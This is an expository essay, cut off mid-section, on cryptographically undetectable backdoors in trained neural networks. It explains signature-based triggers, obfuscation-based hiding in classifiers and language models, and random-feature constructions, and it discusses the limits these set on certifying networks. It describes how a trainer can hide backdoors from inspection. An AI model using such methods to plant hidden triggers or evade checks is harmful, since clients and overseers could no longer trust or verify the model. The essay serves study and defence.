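# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits they set on certifying trained neural networks

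## Backdoors, inspection and certificates

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the network's output on inputs of their choice. For years, some researchers published ways to plant backdoors while others published ways to find them, and nobody knew whether either side would eventually win. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor so that no efficient inspection can distinguish the network from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This affects whether anyone can certify a network that someone else trained.

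In the paper's running example, a bank hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a program that decides on loans. The program takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. Snoogle delivers a program that works well but also contains a backdoor. A customer who knows how to alter the last few digits of the requested amount always gets the loan. Snoogle then sells this knowledge as a "profile-cleaning" service.

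The bank tests the program by counting its mistakes on past applications that it withheld from Snoogle. This measures accuracy well, because the error rate on a few thousand randomly chosen applications is close to the error rate on the whole population, but it is useless for finding a backdoor. Call an input that activates the backdoor a trigger, and suppose that a random application is a trigger with probability $p$. Then $N$ test applications include at least one trigger with probability at most $Np$. If $p$ is $2^{-100}$ and the bank tests a million applications, the chance that any of them is a trigger is below one in $10^{24}$. A larger test set barely helps, since Snoogle can make $p$ smaller far more easily than the bank can make $N$ larger.

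So the bank has to go looking for bad behaviour on purpose, and here the arithmetic turns against it. Write $h$ for the program, $X$ for an application, $Y$ for the right decision and $\ell$ for the penalty for a wrong one. Ordinary testing estimates the average $\mathbf{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)]$. Resistance to small manipulations is a different quantity, the robust loss:

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\max_{\Delta \in \mathcal{B}} \ell\big(h(X+\Delta),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

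where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of changes small enough to count. Random sampling takes care of the average on the outside. The maximum on the inside is a search problem, one for each customer, and if 100 binary digits of an application are free to vary there are $2^{100}$ variants to try. Cleverer searches exist, of course, and the bank can also open the program up and read it. What such an inspection can achieve is a question for cryptography, and it takes some vocabulary.

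### Networks, training and chance

The loan program is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to a category. When there are two categories, they are usually written as $-1$ and $1$. A neural network computes such a function by passing the input, a list of $d$ numbers, through layers of simple units. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit influences those in the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network classifies a set of examples correctly.

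Training also involves chance. *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) explains that training procedures generally start from random weights, because networks otherwise tend to get stuck in poor configurations. The same procedure on the same data therefore yields a different network on each run. An honest trainer delivers one sample from a probability distribution over networks, so the client has no single correct network to compare it with. A dishonest trainer can exploit this randomness by following the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers.

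An adversarial example is an input altered so that the network misclassifies it, whether or not anyone planted the weakness. Even honestly trained networks have them, partly because in $d$ dimensions a random point very likely lies within a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary between any non-trivial classifier's categories. The triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues construct need a much smaller change, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for a small $\varepsilon$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, ignoring constants, the trigger needs a change of 10, while the distance to the boundary is up to 100. Turning an input into a trigger also requires the secret backdoor key, whereas anyone can search for ordinary adversarial examples.

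If a network handles an input correctly, a backdoor trigger made from that input is also an adversarial example. A network with no adversarial examples within some distance therefore cannot contain a backdoor that works within that distance, so a proof of robustness over that distance would rule out both planted and natural weaknesses.

### What "hard" means

Every cryptographic scheme has a security parameter $n$, such as the length of a key, which the designer raises to make the scheme more secure. Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. For $n = 256$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs about 17 million steps, while one that tries all $2^n$ keys needs about $10^{77}$.

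A probability is negligible if it is smaller than one over any polynomial in $n$, once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible because it stays below $1/n^{10}$ from $n = 59$ onward, below $1/n^{100}$ from some larger $n$, and so on for every polynomial. But $1/n^{10}$ is not negligible. Cryptographers use this definition because an efficient attacker can try again only polynomially many times, and a polynomial times a negligible probability is still negligible.

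Most claims about what efficient algorithms cannot do are unproven. Most of modern cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem. Cryptographers therefore work from hardness assumptions, which state explicitly that some problem has no efficient solution. A typical theorem about backdoors shows how to turn any efficient test that detects the backdoor into an efficient algorithm for the problem assumed to be hard. If the assumption is true, no such test exists.

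The evidence for a cryptographic assumption is that people have tried to break it and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) appealed to this tradition in December 2026, when they announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Assumptions can fail, so it matters which ones the backdoors use. One of the main constructions relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. It is hard to find the shortest steps from one grid point to another, or even to estimate their length. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on the mainstream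 systems built from unstructured lattices. The lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues depends on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so the reported attack does not undermine it.

A second recent case shows that an algorithm's efficiency, which describes how its running time grows, can be a poor guide to its speed on inputs of a particular size. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm never beats trying every possibility on inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The backdoor theorems have a similar limitation. They state that detection becomes infeasible as $n$ grows, but somebody still has to work out what that means for a network of a given size.

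### A backdoor as two algorithms

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms. The first, **Backdoor**, is a training procedure. It draws examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, takes the security parameter $n$, and returns a classifier together with a backdoor key:

$$(\tilde{h}, \mathsf{bk}) \leftarrow \mathbf{Backdoor}^{\mathcal{D}}(1^n)$$

The second, **Activate**, takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a trigger $x'$ such that

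$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

For every input $x$ in a stated set, the trigger must be within a fixed distance $\gamma$ of $x$ and flip the classifier's answer. In a variant for networks that output a score between $-1$ and $1$, the key holder also picks which end of the scale to push the score to. In the loan example, Snoogle runs Backdoor once, hands over $\tilde{h}$, keeps $\mathsf{bk}$, and runs Activate for each paying customer.

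This definition is weak on its own. An honest but careless trainer might produce a network that is vulnerable to standard adversarial attacks. If the "key" is a copy of that network and Activate runs one of those attacks, the pair qualifies as a backdoor. The definition doesn't require the mechanism to be hard to notice or the key holder to have any advantage over a stranger. Each of those properties has its own definition.

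### Undetectability as a guessing game

Fix a baseline training algorithm, **Train**, the honest procedure whose outputs the backdoored network must resemble. A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the referee runs Train and gets a clean network $h$; on tails the referee runs Backdoor, throws the key away and keeps $\tilde{h}$. An inspector receives the network without seeing the coin and applies some test $A$, which outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The distinguishing advantage of the test is

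$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\Big|$$

with the probabilities taken over the randomness in the training and in the test.

Suppose a test flags 53% of backdoored networks and 50% of clean ones. Its advantage is the difference between these rates, 0.03. If a fair coin decides whether an inspector receives a backdoored or a clean network, the inspector can use the test to guess which one it is correctly 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% without examining the network. A test that flags every network catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero, because it flags every clean network too.

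A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage, whatever the data distribution. A backdoor that some efficient test could detect with an advantage of 0.03 would therefore not qualify. With that advantage and several thousand fresh networks from the same source, an inspector could be nearly certain which algorithm had produced them. A bank that has bought only one network could be much less certain, so the cryptographic standard is stricter than Snoogle strictly needs.

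The backdoored network must therefore also be about as accurate as a clean one. Measuring accuracy on sample data is an efficient test, and if Backdoor produced noticeably less accurate classifiers, that test would distinguish them from clean ones.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the inspector may look at. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the network, feeding in inputs and reading the outputs, can tell it from a clean one. Quanta Magazine matches this to a company with no machine-learning staff, which hands over its data, does not care what kind of network comes back, and tries out the finished product. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability for any classifier at all, by a construction that uses digital signatures and assumes only that one-way functions exist. (They also define a weaker notion still, for an inspector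 who learns nothing but averages over the data. That is the bank with its held-out applications.)

White-box undetectability means that no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to every weight. This definition fits a client company that knows exactly which architecture and training procedure it wants, lacks only the computing power, and examines the result closely. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, so a backdoor that passes white-box inspection also passes black-box inspection. The reverse is false, because queries may never reveal code that checks for a secret password, even if the check is obvious to anyone who reads the code.

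Both notions limit the inspector to efficient tests. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that limit. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test, however long it runs, can tell the networks apart with more than a small stated advantage. The measure here is the total variation distance between the two distributions over networks, with densities $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$:

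$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_1, \rho_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |\rho_1(x) - \rho_0(x)|\,dx$$

This distance equals the largest advantage any test can have. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01, so after one toss nobody can guess which coin it was with better than 50.5% success, however much computing power they have.

Statistical undetectability is stronger than white-box undetectability in that it holds against tests with unlimited running time, but it can be weaker in how large an advantage it allows a test. Bogdanov and colleagues require only that the statistical distance between the distributions of backdoored and clean networks shrink towards zero as the networks grow. In their construction, a fast test gains a small but non-negligible advantage, so the backdoor would fail the stricter cryptographic definition. For a client with a single network to inspect,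 an advantage of one in a hundred is of little use.

### Undetectable compared with what?

Every version of the game compares Backdoor with a particular Train, so a claim of undetectability means little unless Train is specified. For example, if Train itself plants backdoors, Backdoor can be the same procedure. The two distributions are then identical and every test has an advantage of exactly zero, so undetectability holds trivially.

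Real constructions are less blatant, but the choice of baseline still matters. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that in one earlier white-box result, even the honest networks contain obfuscated circuits, which are deliberately scrambled so that nobody can read them. An inspector cannot treat these circuits as a sign of a backdoor, because the honest networks have them too. But a bank that ordered an ordinary network would have good reason to reject one full of obfuscated circuits. An undetectability theorem is more worrying when its baseline closely resembles the networks people actually train.

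### Who else can use the backdoor

Some of Snoogle's customers might share their original applications and the altered versions that the bank approved, hoping to learn how to alter a new application without paying. If every trigger is the original input plus the same fixed list of numbers, they can find that list by subtracting one original from its altered version. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing its triggers does not help an observer make new ones.

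The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both have the backdoored network. The first can also request triggers for as many inputs as an efficient algorithm has time for. Each tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the network classifies differently, and the first may not return a trigger it has already received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, some efficient attacker of the second kind succeeds equally often, up to a negligible difference.

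The definition of non-replicability does not require that nobody without the key can fool the network, because the network may have ordinary adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, and then no construction could meet that requirement. The definition is comparative instead, so a non-replicable backdoor may add little to what an attacker without the key can already do. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure backdoor strength, which is how much better the key holder does than the best efficient attacker without the key.

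Hiding a backdoor and preventing others from using it are independent aims. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that is both non-replicable and black-box undetectable, but left open whether natural training procedures allow one that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

### Two kinds of certificate

Besides finding no problems, the bank would like a certificate, meaning evidence about the network's behaviour that a second party can check. One kind is a mathematical proof that the network has some property, for instance that no change smaller than a given size alters its decision on a given application. A simple way to prove this uses a Lipschitz bound, a number $L$ such that moving the input by some distance never moves the network's score by more than $L$ times that distance. If $L$ is 2, an applicant's score is 0.6 and the cut-off is 0, then no change of size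 less than 0.3 can change the decision. This holds regardless of who trained the network or what they intended. A certifier, the procedure that accepts or rejects networks, is sound if it never accepts a network lacking the property, and complete if it accepts every network having it. Either is trivial to get alone, since a certifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Practical methods usually keep soundness and give up some completeness. For example, one can find a valid $L$ for a whole network by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input. But the layers may stretch in directions that never line up, in which case the smallest valid $L$ is much smaller than the product, and the certifier can reject a network that has the property.

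The other kind of certificate relies on a heuristic estimate instead of a proof. A heuristic estimate is a best guess at a quantity, computed from the arguments so far and open to revision when a new argument arrives. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced a definition of a heuristic estimator, with neural networks as the main intended use. The guiding rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. Suppose one unit in the loan network is active on a tenth of applications and another on a fifth. Without further information, the estimate is that both are active on a fiftieth. If someone then points out that the first unit is active only when the second is, the estimate rises to a tenth. The first estimate was wrong but reasonable given what was known, so soundness is the wrong standard for it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations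 for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a more suitable standard, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates for some class of networks will be too low, it should already have raised them.

An efficient certifier that reads a network's weights and accepts or rejects the network is also a test in the guessing game. So is an efficient estimator, when the inspector compares its estimate with a threshold. Neither has the backdoor key. Suppose a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for the baseline that the bank asked for. Can a sound certifier still accept the clean networks? And what should a heuristic estimator report about inputs that only the key holder knows how to make?

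## Backdoors hidden behind a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier by leaving the classifier unchanged and attaching a second circuit. This circuit checks each input for a secret pattern and overrides the classifier's answer when the pattern is present. Ordinary inputs must almost never contain the pattern, and the key holder must be able to add it to any input with a small change. A simple checksum meets both requirements, but the construction uses cryptography for the harder task of stopping other people from copying the pattern.

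### A checksum backdoor

Divide the $d$ numbers of an input into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ of nearly equal size. A group's parity is 1 if it contains an odd number of non-negative numbers and 0 if it contains an even number of them. The trainer tosses a coin for each group to choose a secret parity $v_i$. The checksum passes only if every group matches its secret:

$$\bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \mathrm{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n$$

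where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for a non-negative number and 0 for a negative one, and $\oplus$ is addition in which $1 + 1 = 0$. One coordinate of the input, $x_{\text{out}}$, carries the answer the key holder wants. If the checksum fails, the new network gives the old network's answer. If it passes, the new network outputs the sign of $x_{\text{out}}$.

Take nine numbers in three groups, with secret parities $(1, 0, 1)$ and the last number as $x_{\text{out}}$:

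$$(2, -1, 4 \;|\; -3, -5, 1 \;|\; 6, -2, -7)$$

The groups contain two, one and one non-negative numbers, so their parities are $(0, 1, 1)$ and only the last group matches. Suppose the key holder wants the answer $+1$. Changing $-7$ to $7$ sets $x_{\text{out}}$, but it also spoils the parity of the last group, and now no group matches. Flipping the sign of one other number in each group repairs all three:

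$$(-2, -1, 4 \;|\; 3, -5, 1 \;|\; -6, -2, 7)$$

This took four sign changes, which is the worst case, since fixing the parities takes up to $n$ changes and setting the answer takes one more. The changes left the magnitude of every number the same.

With $n = 3$ the backdoor would not stay secret for long. Any given input passes the checksum with probability $2^{-3}$ over the choice of secret, so on average about 125 of a thousand test applications would pass by accident, and anyone could try all eight possible secrets. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value like $n = 2048$, which reduces the chance of an accidental pass to $2^{-2048}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-617}$. A trigger may then need as many as 2,049 sign changes, so the input has to be much longer than that. A loan application with five fields would be far too short, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers,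 so a trigger would change at most about 1.4% of them.

An inspector who can only query this network has to guess a trigger, because until a query passes the checksum, every answer comes from the old network and carries no information about the secret. So $q$ queries find a trigger with probability at most $q/2^n$. Since the two networks behave identically until then, $q/2^n$ also bounds the advantage of any test that makes $q$ queries. The checksum backdoor is therefore already black-box undetectable, without any unproven assumption.

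The parity-based backdoor leaks its secret, so Snoogle could not sell its service for long. Anyone who opens the network can read the secret parities in it. A customer who knows the groups and has a single trigger can compute the secret parities from that trigger, then use them to make triggers from any other application. Even a customer who doesn't know the groups can work them out from enough triggers by solving linear equations.

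### Digital signatures

A phone that receives a software update has to check that the update really came from the manufacturer. The manufacturer attaches a digital signature, which the phone can check but could not have produced. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- $\mathsf{Gen}(1^n)$ produces a private signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$.
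- $\mathsf{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}, m)$ produces a signature $\sigma$ on the message $m$.
- $\mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, m, \sigma)$ accepts or rejects.

The security definition gives a would-be forger a great deal of help. The forger $\mathcal{A}$ knows $\mathsf{vk}$ and may request signatures on any messages at all, as many as an efficient algorithm has time for. It wins by producing a message and signature $(m^*, \sigma^*)$ that $\mathsf{Verify}$ accepts and that it did not receive as a pair. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability:

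$$\Pr\big[\mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, m^*, \sigma^*) = \text{accept} \;:\; (m^*, \sigma^*) \leftarrow \mathcal{A}^{\mathsf{Sign}(\mathsf{sk},\cdot)}(\mathsf{vk})\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The word "strongly" means that a new signature on an old message counts as a forgery too. That detail matters below.

One-way functions are enough to build such a scheme. Leslie Lamport's 1979 design shows how this works for a one-bit message. The signer picks two random strings $r_0$ and $r_1$, keeps them as the signing key, and publishes $f(r_0)$ and $f(r_1)$, where $f$ is a one-way function. The signer reveals $r_0$ to sign the bit 0 and $r_1$ to sign the bit 1. Anyone can apply $f$ to the revealed string and compare the result with the published value. A forger who has seen $r_0$ and wants to sign 1 must find a string that $f$ sends to $f(r_1)$, which means inverting $f$. Each key pair is good for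 only one signature. Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel later removed such limits, and since 1990 cryptographers have known how to build a full signature scheme from any one-way function.

### The signature backdoor

Suppose that inputs are strings of $d$ bits and signatures are $n$ bits long, with $d > n + 1$. Write each input as $x = (w, y, \sigma)$, where $w$ is the bulk of the input, $y$ is a single bit and $\sigma$ is a block of $n$ bits. The dishonest trainer runs the honest training procedure to get a classifier $h$, generates a key pair, and delivers

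$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, (w, y), \sigma) = \text{accept} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is the signing key. To make a trigger, the key holder keeps $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to 0 or 1 depending on the desired output, and overwrites the last block with a signature on $(w, y)$. At most $n + 1$ bits change, so the trigger lies within a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{n+1}$ from the original input, or about 22.6 for a 512-bit signature. Because the signature depends on $w$, a signature made for one customer's application does not work on another's.

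The trainer can add the backdoor to a finished classifier without any training data. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the construction into image classifiers, both as an attack and as a way to mark ownership, but it increased running time considerably.

**Why queries cannot reveal it.** Suppose some efficient test tells $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ by queries with advantage $\varepsilon$. The two classifiers agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the test can gain an advantage only in runs where it happens to query a validly signed input. Hence

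$$\varepsilon \le \Pr[\text{some query carries a valid signature}].$$

A forger could use such a test to forge a signature. Knowing only $\mathsf{vk}$, the forger trains $h$, builds $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ and $\mathsf{vk}$, and runs the test on $\tilde{h}$, applying $\mathsf{Verify}$ to each query as it arrives. If a query contains a valid signature, the forger has obtained a forgery without requesting any signatures. This works with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must be negligible if the signature scheme is secure.

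The argument proves more than black-box undetectability, because the forger needs no secret to assemble $\tilde{h}$ and so could hand over its complete code. Even someone who studies every weight therefore cannot efficiently find an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ disagree. If $h$ has no adversarial examples within that distance, then $\tilde{h}$ has one near every input, but no efficient search can find any of them without the key, even with access to the weights.

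Non-replicability means that having some triggers does not help anyone make more. Suppose that Snoogle's customers, who have $\tilde{h}$ and can buy triggers for any inputs, find two nearby inputs that $\tilde{h}$ classifies differently, neither of which is a trigger they bought. Non-replicability requires that an outsider who has $\tilde{h}$ but no triggers could find such a pair equally well.

If either input in the customers' pair carries a valid signature, the customers have forged it, because every signature they bought belongs to a trigger they are not allowed to return. The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable, because otherwise they might alter the signature in an old trigger to make a new one. So, except with negligible probability, the pair they find is a natural weakness of $h$.

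The outsider can find such a weakness by running the customers' method on an altered network. They generate a fresh key pair $(\mathsf{vk}', \mathsf{sk}')$, replace $\mathsf{vk}$ with $\mathsf{vk}'$ in the code of $\tilde{h}$, and use $\mathsf{sk}'$ to supply every trigger the method needs. The method succeeds as often as before because Snoogle's procedure is equally likely to produce the altered network and the original. It returns two unsigned inputs that $h$ classifies differently. The pair also works against the original $\tilde{h}$, which agrees with $h$ on both inputs because a signature valid under the old key would again be a forgery. The customers therefore gained nothing from buying triggers beyond the triggers themselves.

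### What a reader of the weights can see

The outsider in this proof can swap one verification key for another because the key is visible in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, and they acknowledge that someone who has the network may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the verifier can be built with few layers. Every circuit of logic gates, each with a fixed number of inputs, has an equivalent neural network of the same depth. Verifying a signature may take many sequential steps, but the signer can include a transcript of the whole computation in the signature. The verifier can then check in parallel that each step follows from the previous ones and combine the results. The backdoored network needs only as many layers as the original or a fixed constant, whichever is larger. For some lattice-based signatures the constant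 is 4. A four-layer verifier might look fairly natural inside a large network, but Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that it is hard to spot.

An inspector can reject the network without breaking the signature scheme. Recognising a signature verifier in it is enough, because a loan classifier doesn't need to check signatures. The inspector could also remove the verifier, although most natural versions of this backdoor survive further training. The theorem is therefore a limit on testing by queries. It applies fully to a bank that can only query the network through Snoogle's servers, but much less clearly to a bank that has the weights.

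### Scrambling the program

A trainer who must hand over the weights might try to make them unreadable with an obfuscator, a program that rewrites other programs so that they still do the same thing but nobody can understand how. Ideally, having the rewritten code would be no more useful than being able to query it. Black-box undetectability would then imply white-box undetectability. But Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this ideal for all programs, and cryptographers turned to a weaker notion called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO.

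An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a circuit $C$ and returns a circuit $iO(C)$ that gives the same output on every input. It is secure if no efficient test can tell $iO(C_0)$ from $iO(C_1)$ with more than a negligible advantage whenever $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and agree on every input. For example, "$a$ and $b$" is equivalent to "not (not-$a$ or not-$b$)". If we pad the shorter formula to the length of the longer one and obfuscate both, no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing which result came from which formula.

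Goldwasser and colleagues considered using indistinguishability obfuscation to hide the signature verifier, but warned that its guarantees are too weak to give white-box undetectability. They cover only circuits that agree on every input. The original network $h$ and the backdoored network $\tilde{h}$ disagree on triggers, so their obfuscations are not guaranteed to look alike. Ordinary training also produces $h$ itself rather than an obfuscated version, and anyone can tell an ordinary network from an obfuscated circuit.

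Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, dealt with the mismatch in appearance by changing the baseline. Their honest trainer uses any training procedure, then obfuscates the network and releases only the obfuscated version, a process they call the honest obfuscated pipeline. Resolving the disagreement on triggers required a cleverer idea.

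That idea uses a pseudorandom generator $G$. This is an efficient function that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can tell from truly random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. There are $2^\lambda$ seeds and $2^{2\lambda}$ strings of $2\lambda$ bits, so at most a fraction $2^{-\lambda}$ of those strings are outputs of $G$. With $\lambda = 3$, at most 8 of the 64 six-bit strings are outputs. With $\lambda = 128$, a random 256-bit string is an output with probability below $10^{-38}$.

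Now let $C$ be the honest classifier written as a circuit and $\hat{C}$ the behaviour that the dishonest trainer wants on triggers. For any string $r$ of $2\lambda$ bits, define

$$C_r(w, s, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \hat{C}(w) & \text{if } G(s) = r \text{ and } \mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, w, \sigma) = \text{accept} \\ C(w) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The dishonest trainer picks a secret seed $s^*$, sets $r = G(s^*)$ and releases the obfuscated circuit. The backdoor key consists of $s^*$ and the signing key. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor passes through a circuit that neither trainer would ever release, in which $r$ is a truly random string:

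$$iO(C_{G(s^*)}) \;\approx\; iO(C_r) \;\approx\; iO(C)$$

Here $\approx$ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides with more than a negligible advantage. The left-hand relation follows from the security of $G$. Anyone given a string that is either random or an output of $G$ can build the corresponding circuit and obfuscate it, so a test that distinguished the two obfuscated circuits would also distinguish random strings from outputs of $G$. The right-hand relation follows from the security of iO. A random $r$ is almost certainly not an output of $G$, in which case no seed satisfies $G(s) = r$, the malicious branch never runs, and $C_r$ agrees with $C$ on every input. Their obfuscations are then indistinguishable, provided that the honest pipeline pads $C$ to the size of $C_r$ before obfuscating it. An efficient test can therefore distinguish the backdoored circuit from the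 honest one with an advantage of at most $2^{-\lambda}$ plus two negligible terms.

A hidden backdoor needs a problem that is hard for randomly generated instances, and pseudorandom generators supply one. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a logic puzzle can't replace the generator. In that scheme, the dishonest trainer would include a puzzle that has a solution, and the honest trainer would include one that has none. Telling the two apart is believed to be hard only in the sense that no efficient algorithm can do it for all puzzles. For any particular puzzle with a solution, there is a trivial test that has the solution built in.

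The seed alone would act as a single password for all inputs, and anyone who saw one trigger would learn it. The signature on $w$ prevents this, as it does in the construction without obfuscation.

Neural networks work with real numbers, whereas iO works with circuits, so Kalavasis and colleagues convert in both directions. They round each input to $k$ binary digits. If the network has a Lipschitz bound $L$, the circuit's output stays within $L/2^k$ of the network's, which is about two millionths for $L = 2$ and $k = 20$. They then obfuscate the circuit and turn it back into a network, at most polynomially larger. The conversion uses no secret, so it cannot help an inspector. The leading digits of each input number form the message $w$, and the trailing digits hold the seed and signature. If the first ten binary digits of every number stay fixed, a trigger differs from the original input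 by less than a thousandth of the range in any coordinate.

Language model prompts have no trailing digits in which to hide the seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume there is some way to hide it in a prompt's wording. They prove white-box undetectability for this version but do not prove non-replicability.

### What the change of baseline gives away

The backdoor for classifiers is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could be both, but they had asked about natural training procedures, and the obfuscated pipeline is not one. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that every training procedure admits such a backdoor. For example, a procedure that always returned the same network would give the trainer no way to hide one.

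Bogdanov and colleagues object that this result requires the honest networks to contain obfuscated circuits too. Goldwasser and colleagues had raised a similar objection to 2021 work by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon, who used obfuscation to disguise a model that is right on its training data and wrong everywhere else. Their objection was that such a model does not look like anything a natural training algorithm produces.

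Kalavasis and colleagues defend their baseline on commercial grounds. A developer may want to give customers a network to run on their own machines without exposing its design or training data, and obfuscation might one day allow that. This is a fair reason to want obfuscation, but the bank can refuse it. If the bank's contract requires an ordinary network, the theorem does not apply. If the bank accepts an obfuscated network, it cannot find this backdoor by reading the weights, nor can it extract $\mathsf{vk}$ and check incoming applications for signatures.

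### The cost of obfuscation

For now the bank is unlikely to receive such an offer. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build iO from well-studied assumptions, settling a long-standing doubt about whether it could exist. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) is positive about the theory but describes the result as "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days.

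Constructions of iO have since become more efficient in theory. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best ones now produce circuits whose size is quasilinear in the size of the original, which means it grows only slightly faster than proportionally. The team needed iO for a quantum signature scheme whose keys work only once, but still judged the overhead too large. They called iO of this kind "largely impractical" and implemented their scheme without it.

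The most direct attempt at working code comes from Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation. Its 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, was marked 10% complete and aimed to obfuscate programs with 64 or more input bits in the third quarter of the year. The team described this goal as the first practical iO for programs too large to replace with a table of all their outputs. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, which introduces a podcast interview with the team, described truly practical iO as still a long way off. By comparison, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million input bits at eight bits per number, and classifying it takes millions of multiplications or more.

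## Backdoors hidden in random weights

The white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues hides a backdoor in a network of exactly the form the client ordered, so the client can't reject it for its form, as they could an obfuscated network. The trainer runs the client's chosen algorithm on the client's own data and changes only how the random weights of the first layer are drawn. Any efficient test that could detect this change would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. But the construction covers only a very simple kind of network, and undetectability does not guarantee that the backdoor key is useful.

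### The honest algorithm

The baseline is random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units. For each unit $i$, the trainer draws a weight vector $g_i$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, which follow the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The trainer also draws a phase $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. On an input $x$, the unit computes the feature

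$$\varphi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The trainer never adjusts $g_i$ or $b_i$. Training only chooses the output weights $w_i$, which combine the features into a score and a classification:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\varphi_i(x), \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(S(x)).$$

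Random features are useful because together they measure how similar two inputs are. Averaged over the random choice of $g$ and $b$,

$$\mathbf{E}\big[2\,\varphi(x)\,\varphi(x')\big] = e^{-2\pi^2\|x-x'\|^2}.$$

This similarity is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.29 at a distance of 1/4, and about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ at a distance of 1. The network therefore generalises from each training example to nearby inputs. Older methods get the same effect by comparing every new input with every training example, which is much slower.

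Because the first layer stays fixed, training amounts to finding a linear separator for the features. The backdoor works whichever method the client prescribes for that step, including methods designed to make linear models provably robust.

### Flipping every feature at once

A cosine repeats after a full turn and changes sign after half a turn. The backdoor key is a vector $\mathsf{bk}$, and the dishonest trainer draws the weight vectors so that each one's inner product with the key is close to a half-integer:

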